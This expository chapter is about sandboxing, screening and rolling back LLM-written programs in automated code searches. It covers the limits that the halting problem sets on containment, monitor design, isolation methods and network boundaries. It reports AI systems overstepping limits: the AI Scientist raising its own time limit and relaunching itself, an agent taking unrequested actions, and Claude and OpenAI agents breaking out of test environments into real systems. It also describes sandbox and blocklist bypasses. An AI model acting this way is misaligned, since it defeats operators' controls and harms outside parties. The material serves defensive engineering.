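A program can have no technical faults and still be one the operator shouldn't run, for instance because it uses a component from an unknown publisher. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* therefore divides validation of AlphaEvolve candidates into two parts. Execution safety is about whether the code can run, and covers syntax, compile time, static analysis and compatibility with the machines. Execution policy is about whether the code should run even if it works, and covers code quality, information security, legal compliance and where outside components come from. Tests of correctness and performance come afterwards.

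Policy review is slow when people do it. At five minutes per candidate, reviewing the 250 versions in the sorting search would take about 21 hours, and reviewing a million would take more than 40 working years. Large searches therefore have to automate most of the review or limit it to the finalists. Reviewers can also overlook a harmful line in a long program. Rules on code quality may cause the opposite error by rejecting a fast routine merely because it is hard to read.

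Google Cloud tells users to give a program that fails validation a score such as −10,000 or −100,000, and AlphaEvolve then ignores the program. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* gives −10^12 as an example and has the evaluator skip all later tests. The penalty should be lower than any score a working program could get. In the sorting search, where the score is the negative running time in milliseconds, a correct routine that took two minutes would score −120,000, so a penalty of −100,000 would rank a broken candidate above it.

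Google Cloud's guidance is less clear about whether the LLM's prompts include the reason a candidate failed. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends logging the reason for later debugging and states that AlphaEvolve does not use it as a search signal. According to *Logical architecture*, later prompts include failure details so that the LLM can learn from its errors. Both statements can be true if the details appear in prompts but do not affect which programs become parents.

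The networked candidate's sorting code may be excellent, and if the LLM learns that the import caused the refusal, it can delete that line and keep the rest. A better explanation makes a successful repair more likely. Zheng and colleagues gave three LLMs 75 refused kernel programs to repair. The models fixed 0, 22 and 28 of them at the first attempt when given the verifier's raw log, and 8, 38 and 38 when given a diagnosis of where the safety argument failed. But explanations may also teach the LLM to write code that passes the screen without being any safer.

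### Proof-carrying code

The most demanding screen accepts a program only if it comes with a proof that it is safe. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, call this proof-carrying code. The machine's owner first publishes a safety policy. In one of their examples, a program receives the address of a table entry containing a tag and a data word. It may read both, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero.

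A mechanical procedure then works backwards through the program, instruction by instruction, and produces a logical formula. If the formula is true, no step of the program can break the policy. A program that writes to the data word without testing the tag produces a formula that nobody can prove from the policy. The program's author must prove the formula and attach the proof. The owner recomputes the formula from the code that arrived and checks the proof against it. If someone alters the code on the way, the old proof will usually fail this check, and if it passes, the altered code is also safe.

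The owner doesn't need to trust the program's author, which makes the method attractive for code written by an LLM. Checking a proof took Necula and Lee 1 to 3 milliseconds, after which the program could run at full speed without further checks. Finding a proof is much harder. Necula and Lee automated this step for their main examples, small programs without loops that filter network traffic, but they expected full automation to be impossible in general. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass, which a person or a tool has to supply. Without a proof, the screen rejects even a safe program. The search then has to spend more time looking for a proof or add safety checks to the code, which make the proof easier but slow the program down.

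A proof guarantees only the properties that the policy requires. The looping candidate might come with a valid proof that it never touches memory outside its list, because swapping two items forever breaks no rule about memory. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) likewise guarantees a correct final state only if the program finishes. The looping candidate can therefore pass every check described so far and run until the evaluator's time limit stops it. The operator could also require a proof that every loop ends, but this would reject some good routines that lack one.

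### Why no screen is complete

Turing proved that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Suppose a checker were always right. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops". The checker would be wrong about this program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

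Henry Gordon Rice, an American mathematician, generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem says that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. The theorem does not apply to properties of the text, such as whether a program contains the word "import". Text checks are therefore reliable about what they measure, but the operator often wants to know how the program behaves.

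These results concern every possible program, but many individual programs are easy to judge. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, tested LLMs on 2,328 tasks from a competition for verification tools. The competition awards at most 2 points for a right answer and deducts 32 for declaring that an endless program stops. Two leading models of 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would have come second and third if they had answered only when ten attempts agreed. But when they correctly identified an endless program, they gave a valid proof only about 41% of the time. An LLM could be a useful extra check on the looping candidate, but it would not guarantee a correct verdict.

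### The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply these results to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. They argue that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will harm people. They suppose that such an algorithm exists and derive a contradiction, using the following premises:

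1. The algorithm, Harm(*R*, *D*), always finishes and correctly reports whether program *R* will harm people when it runs on input *D*.
2. Some program, HarmHumans, harms people and takes a finite time to do so.
3. Any program *T* can run on any input *I* in isolation, without harming anyone.

A combined program could first run *T* on *I* in isolation and then run HarmHumans. It would harm people if *T* stops, and otherwise it would never reach HarmHumans. Running Harm on the combined program would therefore show whether *T* stops on *I*. Since this works for every *T* and *I*, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

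Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to containment by assuming that a superintelligent AI must be able to simulate any program on any input. Their strict definition of containment requires a control strategy to stop the AI from acting if its action would harm people and to let it act otherwise. No algorithm can do this in every case, so they conclude that total containment is impossible.

The proof that Harm can't exist is valid, and premises 2 and 3 are hard to dispute. The proof holds even if the screener has an exact definition of harm to people, which nobody has. The step to containment is easier to challenge, because it depends on how containment is defined and on the claim about what a superintelligent AI must be able to do.

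### Refusing what the screen cannot verify

Containment in this sense requires the operator to let every harmless program run, but someone who runs an automated search doesn't have to. A screen that rejected every program would never accept a harmful one, though it would be useless. The eBPF verifier is a practical version of this policy. It rejects any program it can't prove safe, and developers have to deal with the safe programs it rejects by mistake.

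Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that even in the best case, deciding whether a machine is harmful leaves a small rate of error. But these errors can all be rejections of harmless machines. That is often acceptable in a search that can produce another candidate for a few cents. It is harder to accept when there is only one candidate and people badly want to use it, as might be the case with a superintelligent AI.

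### Restricted languages and finite machines

Another reply is that developers can choose what kind of program to write. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), compares the theorem to a known limit on mathematical proof. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, engineers need to understand only particular programs, and they can write those programs to be easier to understand.

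The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because a single program can be impossible to predict across all its inputs, such as one that runs any program it receives. CSER's reply therefore also depends on its claim that an advanced AI need not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that restricted programs could not handle problems as hard as epidemics or climate change. Neither side proves what such an AI would need. For ordinary candidates, K2 shows that a restricted language can be enough for useful work.

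Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI systems from operations that have already been proven safe. A typical neural network always finishes because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. An agent that calls the network in a loop may run forever unless a counter forces it to stop after a set number of steps. Guaranteeing that a system stops makes it possible in principle to check what it will do, but Melo and colleagues caution that a system that always stops is not necessarily safe.

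Real computers also have limited memory, which makes the halting problem solvable for them. With *M* bits of memory, a computer can be in at most 2^*M* states. If a program receives no new input and runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. This doesn't help in practice, because one kilobyte of memory already allows about 10^2466 states. Even very small machines can be hard to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues gave the example of busy beavers, tiny abstract machines that do as much work as possible before stopping. At the time, nobody knew how many steps a five-state machine could run before stopping. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since shown that the maximum is 47,176,870. The proof required determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops.

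A time limit makes the question answerable. An operator can find out whether a candidate will delete a file within 30 minutes by running it in a sandbox for that long, but this is no longer screening, because the candidate has already run. Turing's argument also rules out a general shortcut. If a checker always took only a minute, a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts in the remaining 29 minutes. The sandbox result also covers only the input and duration tested, while a released program may run for years on inputs nobody has tried.

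### Monitoring a run

Some rules are easier to enforce during a run than to verify beforehand. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch each step of a program and stop it if the next step would break a rule. One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stop the program when it first tries to send anything. The allow-list refused the networked candidate because it imports a networking library and might have used it. The candidate never does, so it could run safely under such a monitor.

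Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation happens at a definite point in the run and can't be undone later. "Never open this file" is a safety property. A monitor can't enforce "finish eventually", because a program that has been running for a year might still stop at the next step. It can enforce "finish within a billion steps", which would stop the looping candidate.

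Rules about secrecy are harder to enforce. To tell whether a candidate's output reveals a password, a monitor would have to know what the output would have been with a different password, but it observes only the actual run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as no output after the candidate has read the password, but this also stops candidates that would have kept the password secret.

Even an enforceable rule works only if the monitor can observe every relevant action, can stop the program in time, and is protected from tampering by the program. Observing every action is difficult because a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. Schneider gives an example in which stopping the program doesn't help. A monitor can't guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a shared resource, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

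### What the theorem still rules out

No screen for programs in an unrestricted language can always give an answer while accepting every harmless program and refusing every harmful one. To bound the damage, the operator has to let the screen refuse some harmless programs. If the screen instead accepts some harmful ones, the search will favour those that raise the score, so the screen's past record will not reliably predict its future errors.

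The theorem matters most for candidates that are themselves general-purpose agents. An agent that writes and runs new programs comes close to the machine that Alfonseca and colleagues describe, and it may be much less useful without that ability. No screen can certify in advance that every program such an agent might write is harmless, so an operator who still wants to run the agent has to limit what those programs can access.

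## Isolating the run and clearing up after it

A candidate that passes every screen still has to run on a real computer. Calculation alone can do little more than use up processor time and memory. To open a file, start another program or send data, the candidate has to make a system call, a request to the kernel, which is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. Every kind of isolation restricts what these requests can do. The kinds differ mainly in how much code the candidate shares with the host. A flaw in shared code may let a candidate escape, so sharing less is safer, but it usually makes runs slower or harder to set up.

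### Process limits and system-call filters

The lightest isolation uses controls already in the kernel. The evaluator starts each candidate as a separate process, a running program with its own memory, and limits its processor time, its memory and the size of any file it writes. On Linux, the evaluator can also attach a filter called seccomp, which the kernel applies to every system call. A filter for the sorting routine might let it request memory and read files that are already open, but make the kernel stop it if it tries to open a network connection. The process can't remove the filter, and any process it starts inherits the filter.

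The candidate still shares the kernel, the file system and the user account with everything else on the machine. If the filter lets it open files, it can open any file the account can, because seccomp checks the type of call and cannot read the file's name. Many of the limits also apply per process, so a candidate that starts ten copies of itself gets ten times the memory.

Process limits are reasonable for narrow candidates that need no files, such as formulas, and as an extra layer inside stronger isolation. They add very little time. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox for AI agents that took 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per process when making up to 64 copies of a ready-to-run process.

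### Containers

A container is a group of processes that shares a machine's kernel but has a restricted view of the machine. Linux builds containers from two mechanisms, namespaces and control groups. Namespaces give the group its own file tree, process list, user list and network connections, so a sorting routine can access only the folders that the operator put there. Control groups cap the processor time, memory and number of processes for the whole group, so a candidate cannot exceed these limits by starting more copies of itself. They can limit the speed of writing to disk but not the total amount written, so disk space needs a separate quota.

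The main weakness of containers is that they share the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a design for running AI agents on clusters of servers, recommends stronger isolation for agent-generated code because a single kernel flaw is enough for an escape. The software that sets up containers can also have flaws. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites one in a widely used component, since patched, that exposed the host's files to a specially made container. A container also doesn't protect anything the operator deliberately connects to it, such as a home folder.

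Containers are reasonable when candidates are likely to be faulty rather than hostile and the host holds nothing valuable.

### User-space kernels and microVMs

gVisor, a system from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program, and it handles most of the candidate's system calls itself. When the sorting routine opens a temporary file, gVisor does the work and makes only a small selection of calls to the host's kernel. A flaw in a rarely used part of the host's kernel is then much harder for the candidate to reach.

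The extra layer slows down every system call. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested an early version of gVisor in *The True Cost of Containing* and found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container. In the worst case they tested, opening a file took 216 times as long. Google has since changed how gVisor handles files, so the file-opening figure is out of date, but Podala Narasimha still notes overhead for programs that make many system calls. This overhead can distort a search. A sorting routine that works entirely in memory would run at nearly full speed, while one that uses temporary files would score worse than it deserves.

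A virtual machine gives the candidate a simulated computer with its own kernel. The processor runs the candidate's instructions directly, and a host program called a hypervisor takes over when the simulated computer tries to use hardware. A microVM is a virtual machine with only a few simulated devices, so it starts quickly and has less code that could contain a flaw. Amazon's Firecracker is a widely used example. Kata Containers runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines so that operators can keep their usual tools. A candidate that exploits a flaw in its own kernel gains control only of the simulated computer, although that computer still shares the hypervisor and the physical processor with the host.

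*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports start-up times of about 125 milliseconds and less than 5 megabytes of extra memory per microVM. MicroVMs are a sensible default for LLM-written programs in an ordinary programming language, particularly if other people's work runs on the same host.

### WebAssembly and separate machines

WebAssembly resembles the approach Ray took in Tierra, where candidates ran on a machine that existed only in software. The evaluator compiles the candidate into WebAssembly's instruction set and gives it a block of memory, which is the only memory the instructions can read or write. The instruction set contains no system calls. A candidate can call only the functions that the operator supplies, so a sorting routine given no file functions can't delete a file.

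The candidate and the host share the runtime, the program that translates WebAssembly for the real processor, and a flaw in it could break the isolation. The operator also has to add a time limit, since WebAssembly programs can loop forever. *Not So Fast* (Jangda, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that a standard set of test programs ran on average 45% slower as WebAssembly in one web browser, and 55% slower in another, than when compiled for the processor. WebAssembly suits small, self-contained routines but is a poor fit for candidates that need a graphics processor or large Python libraries, many of which contain code compiled for a particular kind of machine.

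A separate physical machine shares neither a kernel nor a processor with the systems it must not affect, but it may still share a network, storage and user accounts with them. A spare computer on the office network that stores the operator's password is less isolated than a microVM with no outside connection. Restoring a physical machine to a clean state usually takes minutes. A separate machine is reasonable when candidates need direct control of hardware, or when the damage from a hypervisor flaw would be too great to risk.

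Start-up time matters more when runs are short. A million microVMs at 125 milliseconds each need about 35 hours of start-up time, or 14 minutes if 150 evaluators share the work, as in FunSearch. For autoresearch, whose experiments last five minutes, the delay adds about 0.04% to each run. But the sorting routine in Google Cloud's example takes 12.45 milliseconds, so a search that started a new microVM for each measurement would spend about 90% of its time on start-up. Its operator could instead run a batch of candidates inside one microVM, each in its own process or WebAssembly instance. The microVM would protect the host, and the weaker inner layer would only have to protect the candidates from one another.

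### Inputs, credentials and limits

The settings of a sandbox matter as much as the kind of isolation. Podala Narasimha describes a hardened sandbox that uses gVisor, runs code without administrator rights, makes the system files read-only and omits the access token that would let code send commands to the rest of the cluster. The code gets one processor, one gigabyte of memory and 512 megabytes of temporary disk space, and each sandbox is used for only one session. Podala Narasimha supports this design with reasoning and reports no measurements of how many attacks it would stop or how much it would slow the work.

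Similar settings would deal with most of the accidents in the sorting search. If the test lists are read-only, the routine that tidies up by deleting every file in its folder can't delete them, though it still needs a scratch folder for its temporary files. A disk quota stops the routine that writes the same piece repeatedly. A fresh environment for each candidate removes any process an earlier one left running. Keeping passwords out of the environment prevents a candidate from printing them.

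Some runs need a credential, for example to use a paid service. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, suggest giving the LLM a dummy key so that its provider never receives the real one. Code that the LLM writes may still need the real key, and they recommend giving that code only the key for the service it uses. An operator can go further by keeping the key outside the sandbox, in a program that adds it to approved requests. Closing the network limits what a candidate could do with any credential left in the sandbox.

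These settings protect a run only if they are actually applied to it. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models analyse synthetic medical data by writing and running code, reports that its sandbox was isolated in 536 of 540 runs. The other four all involved the same model, which suggests a common cause. At the same rate, a search with a million runs would have about 7,400 unprotected ones. An evaluator can prevent this by starting a candidate only after confirming that the isolation is active.

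### The AI Scientist's time limit

*The AI Scientist* (2024) presents a system of that name that automates machine-learning research. An LLM proposes an idea, edits a file of experiment code, runs it and writes a paper about the results. Its developers acknowledged that the system had minimal sandboxing. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, shows one such edit, which raised the limit from two hours to four.

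This behaviour doesn't require an intention to escape. Raising a time limit is a common repair when a job runs out of time, and the LLM had permission to change the code. Like the other repair, raising the limit would produce a finished experiment, but it would use computing time that the operator had decided not to allow.

Whether such an edit works depends on where the limit is enforced. Suppose the experiment file tells the experiment to stop itself after 7,200 seconds. An LLM that can edit the file can choose its own limit. If a program outside the container instead times the run and destroys the container after 7,200 seconds, changing the number in the file has no effect. The candidate, and any agent that proposes candidates, must therefore be unable to edit the limit, any settings file that contains it, or any process that enforces it.

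In another run described in the same paper, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until a person intervened. In a separate run, it saved a copy of the model after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. A cap on processes would have stopped the first problem and a disk quota the second, even if nobody had foreseen these mistakes. The developers recommended containers, storage limits and restricted internet access.

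They also found that the lack of restrictions had some benefits. They had forgotten to create a folder for the results of one type of experiment, and in every run that produced a paper, the system had detected and fixed the error. A sandbox that made the whole workspace read-only would have prevented that repair. Operators can keep this flexibility by letting the system freely edit a copy of the code and keeping the limits outside that copy.

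The same rule applies to permission checks. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular agents that work with a user's files and accounts. All four enforced their file access rules and processed incoming text at the same privilege level. An operating system avoids this by running its checks in the kernel, where ordinary programs can't alter them. Without that separation, anything that takes over the part of the agent that reads incoming text may also be able to switch off the checks.

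### What later research systems do

Later systems set firmer limits. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a system that runs experiments in a container, which ends a run at its time limit. Each round of debugging was limited to 90 minutes, and each attempt at an experiment was limited to six hours and $10. Its main test made 250 attempts, so it could have used at most 1,500 hours and $2,500. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), on agents that run studies with human participants, lets the coding agent choose its own time limit up to a fixed maximum. The agent can allow more time for a slow statistical model but cannot remove the limit.

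The AI Scientist has limits on both the number and the length of its runs. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) lists a two-hour limit per experiment, at most five experiments and at most four further attempts after an error. If every experiment used all its attempts and each ran for the full two hours, the total would be 50 hours. The time limit alone would not cap the total, because the nu​mber of runs could keep growing.

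*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) runs each experiment in its own container and deletes the container afterwards. The experiment has no administrator rights, gets 8 gigabytes of memory and normally has to finish within five to ten minutes. Standard datasets are read-only. The system can use the network to install software and download data, but rules inside the container cut off access before the experiment starts. Because these rules are inside the container, they work only if the experiment has no administrator rights.

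The setup in *Scientist World* (2026) comes closest to following the rule throughout. The agent can edit anything in its workspace, but the container hides the rest of the computing cluster's files. The agent can't change the program that validates its work, and it has no access to the system's bookkeeping files or the recording of its own actions. It can't install software during a job, so it lists what it needs in two files. The system also disables the command for publishing code so the agent can't decide when its work becomes public.

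### Destroying or restoring the environment

The simplest way to clear up after a run is to destroy its environment. The evaluator copies out the record of the run, deletes the container or microVM, and starts the next candidate from the original image (the saved copy of the software and files a run needs). Deleting the environment removes all the candidate's files and processes, so nobody has to work out what it changed.

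Starting again is wasteful if each run first has to install software or load a lot of data. It also doesn't suit a search that has to return to an intermediate point. Suppose an agent has spent 30 steps repairing a program, and the search will now try five versions of the next step. Each version should start from the state after step 30, so the search needs a snapshot (a saved copy of that state) and rollback (returning the system to it).

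A complete snapshot has to include both files and the memory of running processes. If the search restores only the files, a process that is still running may hold text from a file that no longer exists. If it restores only the memory, the process continues with files that have changed since the snapshot. Autoresearch has the first problem because it restores code with git, which doesn't restore memory.

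Dong and colleagues compared methods of saving and restoring an agent's sandbox. They measured the last three in the table themselves, in searches for fixes to real software.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git working copy | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | Files |
| Copying the whole folder | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | Files |
| Saving and restarting a Docker container | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | Files |
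| Firecracker snapshot | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | Memory |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machines) | 0.84 s | 0.64 s | Files and memory |
| E2B (microVMs) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Files and memory |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Files and memory |

DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what has changed. In the searches that Dong and colleagues studied, an average step changed about 0.005% of the files, measured by size, and 12.2% of the process memory. DeltaBox stores files in a stack of layers, and only the top layer is writable. To save the files, it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. To restore them, it switches back to an earlier stack. To save the memory, it keeps a paused copy of the process, which it copies again when the search returns to that point. The copies share memory until one changes it, so copying takes very little time.

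DeltaBox saves the state in 10.83 milliseconds and hides this delay by saving while the agent waits for the LLM's next reply. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the paused copy is no longer in memory and DeltaBox has to restore from disk. In the software-repair searches, saving and restoring took 39–51% of the total time with other methods and 1–2% with DeltaBox. At that speed, a search can save the state before every test and restore it afterwards, so that leftovers from one test don't affect the next.

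DeltaBox achieves part of this speed by giving up some isolation. Existing sandboxes of this type usually give each branch of a search its own virtual machine. DeltaBox runs many branches inside one, where they share the kernel, all files outside the project folder, and a program that handles network traffic. It doesn't save or restore any of these, so if one branch changed a file outside the project folder, the change would remain after a rollback and could affect other branches. This setup is acceptable for branches of the same repair task if the operator destroys the whole virtual machine at the end, but it would poorly separate candidates that might be hostile to one another.

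### Deciding when to roll back

Fast rollback is useful only if something triggers it when a run goes wrong. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) borrowed an idea from databases, where a transaction either succeeds completely or leaves no changes. The system runs an agent's harmless commands, such as listing files, immediately and blocks those on a list of destructive commands. Before running any other command, it copies the project folder. If the command ends with an error, the system restores the copy. Otherwise, it deletes the copy and keeps the changes.

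Yan tested this on ten scenarios, five with valid commands and five with syntax errors, destructive commands or conflicting software packages. In 20 attempts for each of four categories, the system blocked all 20 destructive commands, rolled back all 20 failures and correctly handled the 40 valid commands. The test was small, so a category with 20 successes out of 20 could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Yan reports that the system adds 14.5% to the time taken, but installing a package took 4.69 seconds without it and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 39%. Most of the extra time went into copying a 250-megabyte folder.

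The more serious limitation is that only an error triggers a rollback. The sorting routine that deletes its test lists does so after sorting correctly, then ends normally. Yan's system would treat it as a success and delete the only good copy of the lists. The same would happen with a program that altered a few numbers without raising an error.

The list of destructive commands might catch some of these cases, but such lists are unreliable. Rashidi describes a study in which an automated system looked for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

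An automated search can throw away every change a candidate makes, whether or not the run succeeded, and keep only the score and the candidate's own code. This is a safer default than an agent working on someone's project can use. The agent's user wants to keep most of its changes, so the system has to distinguish good changes from bad ones.

### Undo and damage confinement

GoEX carries out an LLM's action first, then lets the user either commit it, which makes it permanent, or undo it. Patil and colleagues, who built the system, argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand.

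GoEX offers two ways to undo an action on files or databases. With versioning, it keeps the earlier state, using git for files and the database's own transactions for data. This gives a reliable undo, but other users of a database may have to wait until someone commits or cancels the change. With reversal, the LLM writes a second action that is supposed to cancel the first, such as deleting a row that the first action added. Nobody has to wait, but the LLM may get the reversal wrong.

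GoEX can test a reversal before relying on it. For files, it copies the folder into a container, performs the action and its reversal there, and compares the result with the original. Copying a large database would be impractical, so the LLM writes a small version of it for the test. Since the LLM writes the action, the reversal and the test, it could make the same mistake in all of them.

For actions on outside services, GoEX keeps a table of actions and their reversals and records whether each reversal worked. Patil and colleagues describe the aim as allowing the LLM to be wrong at most once. That limit is reasonable for a message to a colleague but not for a large payment. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the LLM to the actions in it.

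For actions that can't be reversed, GoEX relies on damage confinement, which limits what an action could affect. A user might let an LLM read email but not send it. GoEX looks for the name of a service in the user's request and releases only the matching credentials, so a request to send a message on Slack wouldn't release the key to a bank account. In the damage budget, this reduces D_out, the harm a breach could do. It doesn't limit what happens within the permitted service, where a faulty program could still send the same message a thousand times.

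### Where undo ends

Rollback can restore only what the operator controls, so it can't take back a message that someone has read. The owner of a leaked password can make it useless by changing it, which isn't possible with a leaked medical record. A payment may be refundable, but a refund is a new transaction that depends on the recipient or the bank.

Yan makes the same point about requests to outside services and suggests compensating transactions, which are new actions that counteract earlier ones. If an agent rents a server and a later step fails, the system would cancel the rental as well as restoring the local files, though the operator would still pay for the time already used. Dong and colleagues also leave remote effects outside DeltaBox's rollback. After restoring a state, an agent repeats harmless requests, such as downloading a package. But repeating an order could buy the same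 thing twice, so rollback can add to the harm if the agent no longer has a record of what it sent.

It is safer to hold outward effects until someone or something has approved them. *Cordon* (2026) presents a system that groups all the steps of an agent's task into one transaction. The system stages local changes and queues outward effects until the whole task is ready to commit. Suppose an agent prepares ten emails and a check finds private data in the fourth. If the emails are still queued, the operator can discard all ten. If the agent had sent each one as soon as it was ready, three would have gone out before the check stopped the fourth.

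Holding effects back doesn't work if the next step depends on the response. An agent that books a flight can't put the booking reference in a calendar before the airline issues it. The operator has to authorise the booking, simulate the airline's response or do without that step. As with policy review, people are also too slow to approve each effect in a large search. Most automated searches can avoid the problem because their candidates have no reason to contact anyone.

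### Separate lines of research

An operator who wants to combine these methods will find little evidence on how well they work together. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the safety of running AI agents' code and actions and sorted them into 17 categories. Five papers were about isolation, including those by Yan and by Dong and colleagues. Six were about access control, which decides what an agent may do with the things it can reach, for example by withdrawing a permission once a subtask is finished. None of these 11 papers compared isolation with access control on a shared test, so they don't show whether a stronger sandbox or finer permissions would stop more attacks, or how much protection the two would give together.

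Two further papers were about the gap between checking something and using it. For example, a screen might approve a sorting routine, but another process might replace the file before the evaluator runs it, so the evaluator would run an unchecked program. One way to prevent this is to copy the candidate to a place that no candidate can write to, then check and run that copy. The problem is harder for agents that work with changing files and websites. In one of the two papers, combining several defences reduced the share of runs with this flaw from 12% to 8% on a set of 66 tasks.

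Rashidi points out that research on agents' tools deals with much the same flaw under a different name. An agent may check a tool's description when it first connects and trust the tool from then on, even if the description changes. The papers on these two problems don't cite each other, although checking again right before use might help with both.

The review also found that none of the access-control papers dealt with agents that do more than their task requires while staying within their permissions. In one study it covers, the coding agent Claude Code took no unrequested actions when its instructions stated what it was authorised to do. Without that statement, the rate of unrequested actions rose to 17.1%. The AI Scientist's edit to its time limit was similar, since the system had permission to change the experiment code.

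## Replacing the live internet with copies and simulators

The harm a breach can do usually depends on the network. A candidate that escapes from its microVM on an unconnected computer can damage only that computer and its contents, and the operator can estimate the value of both beforehand. On a networked computer, the candidate can also affect every machine that accepts its requests, and if it gains control of one of them, it can affect whatever that machine can contact. Suppose a sandbox's rules let it contact only one server, which stores software packages and fetches new ones from the internet. A candidate that took over that server could still reach the whole internet. Disconnecting the server from the internet would limit the damage to the server and the computer running the sandbox.

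Separating a run from the operator's own systems does little to protect outside parties. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran its cybersecurity evaluations on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. But a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment left a route to the internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

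### Narrowing access

The safest starting point is default refusal, an allow-list under which the network blocks every connection that no rule permits. The search for a faster sorting routine needs no exceptions, because the evaluator can copy the program and the test lists into the sandbox and copy the score out.

Searches that train models or analyse data often need software and datasets from the internet. The operator can approve particular websites, but a candidate can then use everything those websites offer a visitor. A site that hosts code also accepts uploads, so a candidate allowed to download from it could also publish there. A proxy, a program that receives each request and forwards only those that meet its rules, can restrict the candidate to downloads. But a download request still contains text that the candidate chose, so it can carry some data out.

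A package mirror is a local copy of software that candidates may install. A mirror filled before the search starts needs no outside connection during a run, but it can't supply packages nobody foresaw. A mirror that fetches missing packages on request is more convenient, but it needs its own outside connection during the run. Scientist World shows how a search can use the safer, prefilled kind, by having its agents list the software they need before a job starts.

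Each run should also have its own credentials, which expire when the run ends, so that a leak exposes less and affects only one candidate. If 1,000 runs share one password, the operator can't tell from a service's records which run misused it, and cancelling it stops all of them. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026) describes a commercial product that gives every run its own microVM and keeps the real credentials elsewhere. The vendor is also moving enforcement of the network rules to a separate processor outside the host, so that they would still apply to an agent that had escaped its sandbox. These are the vendor's claims, without test results, but the design avoids the weakness of AutoResearchClaw's network rules, which sit inside the container.

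### Supporting services are part of the boundary

Large searches usually keep a few connections for the operator's own purposes. A package service supplies software, a logging service stores the record of each run, a metrics service collects measurements such as memory use, and an authentication service checks who is making a request. Any of these could become an unintended way out of the sandbox, because each runs on a machine outside it, accepts data that the candidate can influence, and has connections of its own. A logging service that gathers records from thousands of machines may be able to contact all of them. It is therefore part of the sandbox's boundary, and its flaws matter as much as a hypervisor's.

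OpenAI says it had disabled internet access in its sandboxes for some tasks but still let them contact Artifactory, a third-party package service, so that models could install software. In July 2026, its agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then removed many connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that AI agents that OpenAI set to attack these remaining services found vulnerabilities in almost every one.

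The risk grows with the number of services. If each service has an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that a candidate could use, the chance of at least one such flaw is 26% with six services and 46% with twelve. OpenAI's result suggests that 5% is far too low against a capable attacker. However, a flaw in a service may not give a candidate a complete route out. OpenAI said in its announcement of 23 October 2026, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that the attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

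Removing a service is the surest remedy. If the operator needs it, a one-way link reduces the danger. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction, for buildings that protect AI models from theft by foreign states. In an automated search, a diode could carry log entries out of the sandbox while preventing two-way communication between a candidate and an outside machine. The log entries would still leave the sandbox, and they could do harm if the program that reads them has a flaw.

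### OpenAI's offline environment

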